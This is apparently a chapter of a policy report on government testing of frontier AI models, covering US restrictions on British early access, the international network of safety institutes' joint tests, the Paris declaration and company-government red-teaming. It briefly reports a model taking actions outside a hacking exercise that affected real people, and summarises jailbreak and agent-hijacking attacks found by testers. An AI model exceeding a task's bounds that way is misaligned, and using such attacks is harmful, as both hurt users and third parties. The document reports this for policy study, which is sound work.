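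A delay long enough to make membership attractive could thus leave outsiders unprotected for a whole generation of models. Warnings about attacks in progress cannot be delayed. The most defensible mix is probably to publish warnings and basic methods at once, hold new test sets back from outsiders for a few months, and reserve expert help for members. The reward for joining would be modest, but members could withhold it from outsiders without much embarrassment.

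### How Britain lost and regained early access

All of this depends on the club controlling what it offers. But companies control the most valuable item in the table, access to unreleased models, and in 2026 the US government began to decide who could have it.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of a single model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was initially for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, the administration placed an export control order on Anthropic around the middle of the month, and the company pulled both models. The models' hacking ability had alarmed officials and Wall Street.

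The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office then asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

An executive order President Trump signed earlier in June promised a "voluntary process" in which companies would show their models to the government 30 days before a wider release, and ruled out turning it into a licensing regime. But *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reported that, according to OpenAI executives, no such process existed yet. By 18 July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers, according to *The White House is now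 deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026).

UK AISI was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 that month, so the June order kept the model from British testers only briefly, if at all. During the tests, in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August.

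In September Anthropic withheld the next version, Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report in which people familiar with the matter said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

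Anthropic at first gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that the company had not linked the decision to the agency's findings about Mythos 5. Pressure from Washington fits the evidence better than irritation at those findings, though irritation is a possible motive. Anthropic's announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and the company wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. Some outside testing did take place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 1 September, cites tests by METR, a private evaluator, of how far the model could automate AI research.

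On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the United States had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

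American officials said they made the request to ensure that US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the government was doing this "because they're American companies" and had the same policy for every new frontier model. That policy is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's record of testing models before release, unless earlier American reviews finished early enough for UK AISI to do so.

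UK AISI's public response was restrained. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model, while British ministers worked in private. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the Telegraph's account that access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had resumed.

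*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes the change more narrowly, saying that American developers could again share models with Britain without running afoul of the administration. This permits the companies to share their models but doesn't entitle Britain to them. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented, so the reason for the change is uncertain. Narayan's lobbying may have worked, or the American reviews may have ended.

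Cooperation with OpenAI has clearly resumed since then. UK AISI received GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) confirms that the institute tested the model with its cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not have done. The evidence for Anthropic is a little less direct. On 23 October, the company and UK AISI published parallel investigations of the July incident; the institute's is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, launched on 9 November, has a section on UK AISI's testing. For Google DeepMind, there is only the Telegraph's account.

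Other governments probably had no better access than Britain during the restrictions. Bloomberg reported that the United States had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, a rule that would have covered officials in Tokyo and Brussels as well as London. Mythos 5.1 was also available only to American organisations at first. Both Reuters and Butcher describe the October reversal as a change for Britain and mention neither the EU nor Japan. Organisations can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but using a finished model is a smaller benefit than testing it before release.

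### Why a revocable offer attracts fewer members

For about six weeks, counting from the Mythos 5.1 system card to the reported reversal, Britain lost its place in the queue for evaluation access. Britain is a close ally and has what Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government AI body. A smaller country considering the same bargain could not be sure that its own interruption would be as short, or that quiet lobbying by its minister could end it.

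A government that wants to test unreleased models would be in a weak position because it has to spend first. It has to hire scarce experts, build secure laboratories and perhaps pass laws, and much of that spending is worth less if the models stop arriving. Economists call this the hold-up problem, in which one side invests in something that is valuable mainly within a relationship, and the other side can then change the terms. Ordinarily the two sides could write a contract to prevent this. Here the company owns the model, but its home government can stop the sharing, and that government may have promised the testing government nothing.

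Suppose a state spends 30 on staff and laboratories. Access to models is then worth 15 a year to it, and the duties of membership cost 5 a year, so over five years it gains 50 and comes out 20 ahead. Now suppose there is a 20% chance each year, starting with the first, that access ends for good and the duties end with it. The state can then expect only about 2.7 years of access in those five years, for a gain of about 27. That is less than the 30 it spent, so it should turn down the offer even though the benefits and duties are the same as before.

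The supplier can also exploit the investment without ending access. Once the state has invested its 30, it will stay as long as each further year brings any gain. The supplier could therefore raise the annual duties from 5 to almost 15 without driving the state out.

Averages may understate the risk, because governments do not cut access at random. American officials intervened over the newest models, and in June specifically over those with unusual hacking ability. A partner could receive nine models out of ten and miss the one it most needed to examine. It might also find its own concessions hard to reverse, particularly if it had passed new laws or halted a domestic project. China may have the same worry, on a larger scale, about a deal to stop developing very advanced AI.

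### Making the offer more dependable

A written agreement with a company could specify which models the partner will see, how long before release, and with which safeguards removed. It could also require notice before any interruption. Companies have so far let UK AISI test their models voluntarily, which made it easy for them to comply with the White House in September. A contract might have given them grounds to resist what was, by most accounts, only a request. It would not have helped against the export control order in June, because a contract cannot override the laws of the company's own country.

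To protect itself against that, the partner needs a promise from the supplier's government. The promise would almost certainly contain an exception for national security, which was the stated reason for withholding the models. An agreement could still make the exception harder to use, for instance by setting a deadline for the American review or by requiring a senior official to give written reasons for a delay. It could protect the partner better by letting the partner's own duties lapse whenever its access does, though the partner would still risk its initial investment.

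Having several suppliers gives a partner limited protection, because the leading ones answer to the same government. A partner with agreements at both OpenAI and Anthropic would have lost both in September. Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American parent, and if the Telegraph is right, US restrictions also covered its models. A partner could diversify by turning to developers in other countries or to models with downloadable weights, which no government can recall. But those may not be the models that a safety institute most urgently wants to examine.

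In-house capacity is more promising. If 10 of the 30 in the example went on work the state would have wanted anyway, membership would have to make up for only the other 20, and the expected 27 would be enough. UK AISI's test networks are this kind of work, because Britain can run Zero Energy on any model it can obtain and use what it learns to defend its own systems.

Skilled testers also give a partner bargaining power. The Next Web reports that UK AISI's results supported OpenAI's own judgement that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and a developer may well want that kind of independent check. But this bargaining power is limited because companies can use other testers, as METR's work on Mythos 5.1 shows. The US government also has its own testers at CAISI, which had agreements with five major developers by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S.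 ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. Access then does not depend on a company's goodwill, but a developer under an American export order could still keep its strongest model out of Europe.

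## What has the network of AI safety institutes given its members?

Britain gets early access to American models through its own arrangements with the companies that build them. It also belongs to what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of nine countries and the European Union whose institutes share testing methods and have tested models together. The Network is the closest thing so far to a club that offers governments help with evaluation.

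### From Seoul to Seoul

Governments agreed to create the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the founding document set no specific goals. The signatories wanted their institutes' work to fit together and listed what cooperation "may include", such as sharing resources and developing tests jointly.

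The members first met in San Francisco that November, in a meeting chaired by the United States. They were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. A fact sheet for the meeting, NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and voices. Little of this money was a benefit of membership. South Korea was funding its own institute's programme, and Australia was funding its own national science agency. The US government offered $3.8 million for work in countries that partnered with its aid agency, USAID, which the Trump administration closed the following year.

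In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the Network's name, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. In July 2026, the members met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as in 2024.

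### Three joint tests

The Network's main shared work has been three rounds of testing.

| Date | Led by | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a test in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (hacking) | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking exercises |
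| July 2025 | Singapore (leaks and fraud), UK (hacking) | Unnamed, some open and some closed | About 1,500 tasks for AI agents in nine languages, hacking exercises |

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that in the first round, three institutes gave Meta's Llama model the same school maths problems and got scores that differed by more than five percentage points. By sharing their code and logs, they traced the gap to how each institute's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

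The reading test included questions with no answer, to see whether the model would invent one. The institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for this test. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the prompt, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's.

A nine-point gap on one model matters a great deal if governments are going to rely on one another's results, because a regulator in Paris or Nairobi could not have known whether a low score meant a weak model or a weak prompt. The institutes discovered this problem with little at stake, on old tests that they admitted were probably too easy to tell good models apart.

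In the second round, the institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes the method. The institutes took 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). They translated these into nine languages, which produced more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran them all, another AI model judged the replies, and speakers of each language checked its judgements.

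Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In Swahili, Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. The tests were run only once in each language, and most languages had few human reviewers.

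Britain tested Mistral Large's hacking ability. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), Britain ran 40 tasks in both English and Korean and 13,000 prompts from a French test, each ten times. This time everyone agreed on the prompting method beforehand and used Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, which made the results quicker to review.

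The third round tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents passed about 40% of the English tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In their best languages, the two models passed about 57% and about 35%. Chat models had done much better in earlier tests, where the best results reached about 99%, though the models and topics were different.

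The two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. An institute that relied on them alone would have passed agents that its own staff considered unsafe.

In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office varied the settings to see which ones mattered. Letting a model process 5 million tokens (word fragments) instead of 2.5 million produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the simulated computers appeared in 13 to 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

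The United States did not take part in this third round. The full report on the round, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), lists only the other nine members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which codes what each institute did in each round, confirms the absence. It has 29 records, one fewer than if all ten members had taken part in all three rounds.

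The American role had already shrunk in the second round. In its summary, the Network thanks the United States for input on the hacking results, but neither Vij and colleagues nor the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the country among the participants in the language tests. It is unclear why the United States missed the third round, but the new mandate that the US commerce secretary gave CAISI in June 2025, a month before the results came out, may have been part of the reason.

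*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The Network has since put its effort into written guidance.

### What members received

The most useful thing members received was a better understanding of how to test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reflects the pilot's lesson about cut-off answers and differing prompts throughout. It recommends that evaluators decide what they want to measure before they choose a test, and avoid tests on which every strong model scores near the top. It also recommends always scoring replies in the same way, but allows evaluators to adapt the prompt to each model when measuring the most it can do, because a badly chosen prompt can hide an ability.

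The document covers only the simpler part of an institute's work, running existing tests that software can grade. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of agents and advice on building new tests. It is public and written for outside evaluators both "in the Network and outside of it", so a government that never joined can use the whole document.

The members have published most of their other conclusions too. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should report their uncertainty and let others repeat their work. The members had not settled how much to share when a test could help someone do harm. Canada's institute later argued for openness in general but for withholding sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons. Members may benefit from exchanging such details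 privately, but outsiders would not see this, and its value is hard to estimate.

Members also got useful practice from working together, though it fell well short of a training programme. During the pilot, experts from three institutes met every week. In the second round, Singapore wrote a guide for human reviewers and gave the other institutes a tool to calculate their results. Institutes with few technical staff could take part by bringing in outside help. For the agent tests, the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) credits researchers from five outside organisations, including a university and several small firms.

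Some of these contacts have led to further work. The agent tests had shown that an agent can mishandle sensitive data even when it has no harmful goal. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which tested agents on 12 routine office tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival. They also used the project to share expertise. They could have arranged the project without the Network, but the Network gave them the problem to study and colleagues who had already worked on it.

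Standing is harder to measure, but Singapore seems to have gained the most. It helped lead all three rounds, and GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* describes it as co-leader of the Network's testing work. In 2026 its media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a red-teaming contest for more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries, with observers from the Network (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*, 2026). Most of those countries are not members, so Singapore was also sharing some of its expertise outside the Network. A club can reserve leading roles for its members, which it cannot do with a published guide, but only a few members can hold them.

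There is no sign that any member got access to an unreleased model through the Network. Anyone could download the models in the first two rounds. The third round included at least one closed model, which the institutes did not name, but nothing suggests that it was unreleased. Early access still comes from agreements between a company and a particular institute, so Britain's nine partners could do little to help when the US government interrupted Britain's early access in 2026.

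Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, foresaw that even the results of such tests would be hard to share. Sharing them would let every member learn about a model that only one had tested. But companies might then be less willing to allow testing, and governments would hesitate to share findings that affected national security. Both objections are stronger for tests that reveal more.

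### What members promised

Members promised almost nothing in return. In the network's one-page mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), they "plan" to work towards common practices and to share results "as appropriate". They did not commit to regulating their developers, reporting incidents, sharing any particular finding or even joining the tests. The United States skipped the third round of tests, remained a member, and hosted the next meeting five months later.

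The founders also did not make any safety commitment a formal condition of entry. Adan and colleagues observed in late 2024 that the Network had no procedure for deciding who was eligible, and was more a gathering of institutes than an organisation. They proposed three tiers. Governments with well-resourced institutes and strong cybersecurity would be core members, with votes and access to everything the group shared. Governments at an earlier stage could be associates with access to some of it, and companies, universities and others could be observers.

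That plan would have given governments a reason to build a proper institute, because doing so would have moved them up a tier. The members appear not to have adopted it. UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting in July 2026 mentions only the original ten members and does not distinguish between them.

The participation condition is therefore easy to meet. Joining takes some staff time and travel, which a government can limit. But members also gain little over outsiders, who can read the guidance and the test results too. The Network is shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense, so we cannot learn from its record whether testing help would persuade a government to accept a real constraint.

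### Did the benefits draw anyone in?

Most members had decided to evaluate AI before the Network had anything to offer them. The United States and Britain announced their institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. Canada and South Korea had announced plans for theirs by the San Francisco meeting. France, Australia and Kenya joined without a body called an AI safety institute. France has since set up a national institute for AI evaluation. The prospect of membership may have encouraged it to do so, but two French research organisations had already announced an evaluation programme in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit.

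Kenya is the only African member and the one with the most to learn from richer institutes. It was not among the members expected in May 2024. CSIS recounts that Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement and looked set to join, but that in September the US secretaries of state and commerce named Kenya as the final member instead. Germany and Italy now take part only through the EU. The choice of Kenya seems to have had more to do with diplomacy than with any promise it had made about safety.

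Since then, Kenya has provided Swahili expertise for the second round. In the third, it wrote new tasks and tools for the agents, translated test material, checked the results and helped analyse the hacking transcripts. But the published accounts do not list it among the institutes that ran the models. Singapore ran the Swahili tests in the second round, and Britain, Australia and the EU ran the hacking tests in the third.

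In exchange, Kenya got evidence about a problem that larger countries might have neglected. In the pilot, Llama did far worse in Swahili than in English, and in the second round, safeguards partly failed in Swahili. Tanzania, where most people speak Swahili, can use the same findings without having joined. Kenya's own gain is mainly its staff's experience and its say over what the tests covered. These benefits may well justify Kenya's modest contribution, but that does not show that Kenya joined to get them.

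India is a better test, because it had reasons to join and has not joined. It signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, the first AI safety summit, in 2023. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment argued that an Indian institute would build expertise and make it easier to align Indian rules with those of foreign markets. India announced an institute in January 2025 and hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, where the Network's members planned to meet. It is unclear whether India wanted to join, or whether the members wanted to admit it, so its absence does not show whether the benefits were too small.

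India has still received much of what the Network produces. The second round tested models in Telugu and the third in Telugu and Hindi, languages spoken mainly in India. The testers found that the models produced more invented or garbled text in Telugu, and they published this finding publicly. A government in India's position gains little more by joining, except influence over what the Network tests next.

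The Network has not grown in two years, while a rival body attracted many more states at once. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China proposed, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The comparison is rough because WAICO is open to any sovereign state, whereas the Network chose its members. Still, the figures suggest that many poorer countries will sign up to a body that promises them cooperation on AI before it has delivered any.

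### What Washington wants from it

Supporters of the Network in 2024 mostly argued that it would make its members' work cheaper and more consistent. CSIS thought that agreed definitions and tests would spare companies from proving a product safe differently for each government, which would also help trade. Institutes could divide up research instead of repeating it. Adan and colleagues hoped that the members would agree on what a good company safety framework looks like, so that governments could tell a serious one from an empty one.

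The US government's stated reasons for taking part put more emphasis on national interests. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (February 2026) says that CAISI participates in the network to encourage practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. When Britain became the network's coordinator, its AI minister, Narayan, spoke instead of building trust so that people everywhere could benefit from AI.

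The American statement is less of a retreat from cooperation than it may seem. CSIS had recommended the Network as a way to extend American leadership. It argued that the group's work would mostly affect US companies, and that the EU might draw on it when deciding what the AI Act required of them. Working with European officials in the Network would let the Americans influence those rules early. The clearest change since 2024 is that Washington now states this aim openly and does less of the joint testing.

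The United States has gained a fair amount from the Network. The Network's best-practice document builds on a draft guide from NIST, so American ideas about testing now reach evaluators in many countries. This suggests that influence over standards can be an incentive to join, which proposals for sharing tools tend to overlook. A country that doesn't need anyone else's tests may still care a lot about whose tests become the standard. This incentive works best on powerful states, and giving one of them more influence leaves less for the others.

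### Britain and Canada's closer partnership

Some governments have sought to share more with each other than is easy in a network of ten members. On 13 October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a May 2024 agreement between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two countries will develop compatible security standards, hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to test them, and share more information. They will share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

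Those channels are the main thing the partnership adds. Adan and colleagues had suggested that institutes share methods for testing national security risks only with partners who already exchange intelligence. Six of the Network's ten members are outside the Five Eyes, including Singapore, the Network's most active tester. If the most sensitive warnings go through these channels, the Network will be left with the material that is safest to publish.

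A secret warning about a new model is a poor incentive for joining a safety regime, even though it would be worth far more to a government than a guide to automated testing. Singapore could adopt the strictest AI rules in the world and still not be in the Five Eyes, because membership depends on decades of military and intelligence ties. Britain and Canada are also sharing with a partner they already trusted, so neither needs much persuading to take part.

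The rest of the agreement is tentative. The two governments will "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and they have not announced a date or a model for the first joint test. The agreement also does not guarantee Canada early access to the models that companies show to Britain.

### The Paris Declaration

Four weeks later, on 9 November 2026, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a declaration on AI safety and security, also known as the Paris Call. This arrangement was larger and more public, and it included both companies and governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, ten companies and four research or advocacy groups as the first signatories, and leaves the declaration open for others to sign.

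By the next morning, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also listed nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Japanese company Sakana AI was on the first list but not this one.

The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also notes that China, Google and Meta were absent. Together they control many of the world's most capable models and much of the computing power behind them.

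The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework is to include shared technical standards and tools, and to focus on hacking, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on models that escape human control. The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except for sensitive ones, in a standard format. A public repository would hold these findings along with material such as red-teaming methods and test software. A separate part of the declaration covers alerts about serious incidents.

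A standard format would address the problem that the Network's pilot exposed, since readers could see which prompts and settings produced a score. The repository could save a new institute months of searching. But anyone may use it, so those who haven't signed the declaration get almost all the benefit that signatories do.

The duties go further than the Network's, at least for companies. Frontier developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets UK AISI test its models could probably keep that promise without changing anything. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc points out that it sets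 no shared limits on risk.

The repository probably did not attract the companies, because the largest already have better tools than most governments. They may have signed to influence the framework, to please governments that buy their products or to prevent stricter laws. Free tests and findings could be worth more to Sierra Leone, which has no seat in the Network, but it would have them even without signing.

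The declaration also gives the Network a role in making evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. But only four of the Network's ten members had signed it by 10 November. The other six included Singapore, which has led much of the Network's testing, and the United States, whose draft guide the Network's guidance builds on.

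## Why do AI companies let governments test their models?

American law does not require an AI company to sign an agreement that gives an institute early access to its models, but by August 2026 all the best-known American developers had agreed to let the US government examine their models before release. This exposes a commercial secret to officials, so the companies must either expect something in return or fear the consequences of refusing.

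### The American agreements

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) points out that the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding.

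The Trump administration kept the agreements, but CAISI renegotiated both to fit the administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements now "reflect updated MOUs", so they are presumably still not binding.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre's agreements let it evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and carry out related research. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, because a refusal to answer a dangerous question does not show whether the model could answer it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the day of the announcement, including some of unreleased models, so that total mostly reflects work done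 before the three new agreements.

The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. A detailed question about nuclear weapons may itself be secret, so officials can only put it to a model on a system restricted to people with clearance. CAISI leads the unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. (CAISSI is the centre's new name, but CAISI is still more familiar.) Experts from these agencies can take part in the tests and give feedback through TRAINS, a task force that CAISI convenes. A company may learn only that its model failed a classified test, without seeing the questions, which would make the fault harder to fix.

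These arrangements don't oblige a company to act on what the testers find. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that neither the developers nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Companies therefore give up little by joining. They lose some secrecy and staff time, but they still decide whether to release their models.

### Britain's voluntary arrangements

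UK AISI also relies on voluntary cooperation. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the work two purposes, helping governments understand the risks of AI and helping developers make their systems more secure. UK AISI is better equipped for both than its US counterpart, CAISI. Transformer put UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. The funding gap is wider without a temporary loan that CAISI received. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives CAISI's regular budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

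The difference also appears in system cards, where developers describe a model's tests and risks. The cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. CAISI may have reported flaws privately. But a company that wanted only expert testers would have had more reason to work with UK AISI than with CAISI.

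### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they gained

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with the two institutes on the same day in September 2025. Both accounts describe faults that government testers found and the companies fixed.

The clearest case concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. CAISI got early access to it and then tested the released version in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

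CAISI found the problem after OpenAI had released the product, so testing before release would not have been enough. The company similarly wrote that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than a single evaluation before launch.

OpenAI's work with UK AISI followed that pattern. The institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would try again. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to change its software, correct how it enforced its policies and retrain some of the classifiers that detect misuse.

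OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full set of safeguards much stronger by the end. Finding an attack that worked on a wide range of harmful requests had become difficult, and anyone developing one would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them first.

According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both institutes tested several versions of the company's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. These classifiers are filters that look for attempts to misuse a model. The institutes found a range of weaknesses, both then and after release. Anthropic could patch some of these, but one was serious enough that the company redesigned the structure of its safeguards.

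These accounts come from the companies, which chose which results to publish. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* adds political background but takes its account of the tests from the companies. Neither company estimated what the work cost, or whether its own staff or a private firm would have found the same faults. OpenAI also had other testers, and its campaigns to test its biological safeguards ran to more than 5,000 hours. But at least some of the findings were probably useful, because a company is unlikely to redesign its safeguards just for publicity.

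The companies had to reveal a lot to get these results. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without certain protections, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. Anthropic supplied documents on how its safeguards worked and let testers see its classifiers' scores. Both companies concluded that deeper access produced better findings. The value of the testing therefore depends on how much the company trusts the testers. A wary company that offered only ordinary access would get a weaker test and might decide that testing was not worth the trouble.

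### Services that a company could not easily provide for itself

Private firms also sell red-teaming, so government help is most attractive where only a government has the knowledge. Microsoft gave this as a main reason for signing agreements with CAISI and UK AISI, which it announced together in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Microsoft regularly tests its own models, but it argues that testing for national security threats depends on expertise that only these institutes and their partner agencies have.

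One example is a classifier that Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to detect people trying to misuse Claude for nuclear purposes. Anthropic was already running it on real conversations when it announced the work. Although the agency could choose which companies got its expertise, Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, so that others could build similar safeguards with the agency.

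Comparing many companies' models is another service that suits an outside body. Gray Swan, a private security firm, ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack AI agents, which means using material an agent reads during a task to make it act against its user. CAISI, UK AISI and several frontier developers then analysed the data with Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and that every model was hijacked at least once.

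The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer with a vulnerable model could therefore learn a lot from attacks on its rivals' models, while a developer with a resistant model would learn less.

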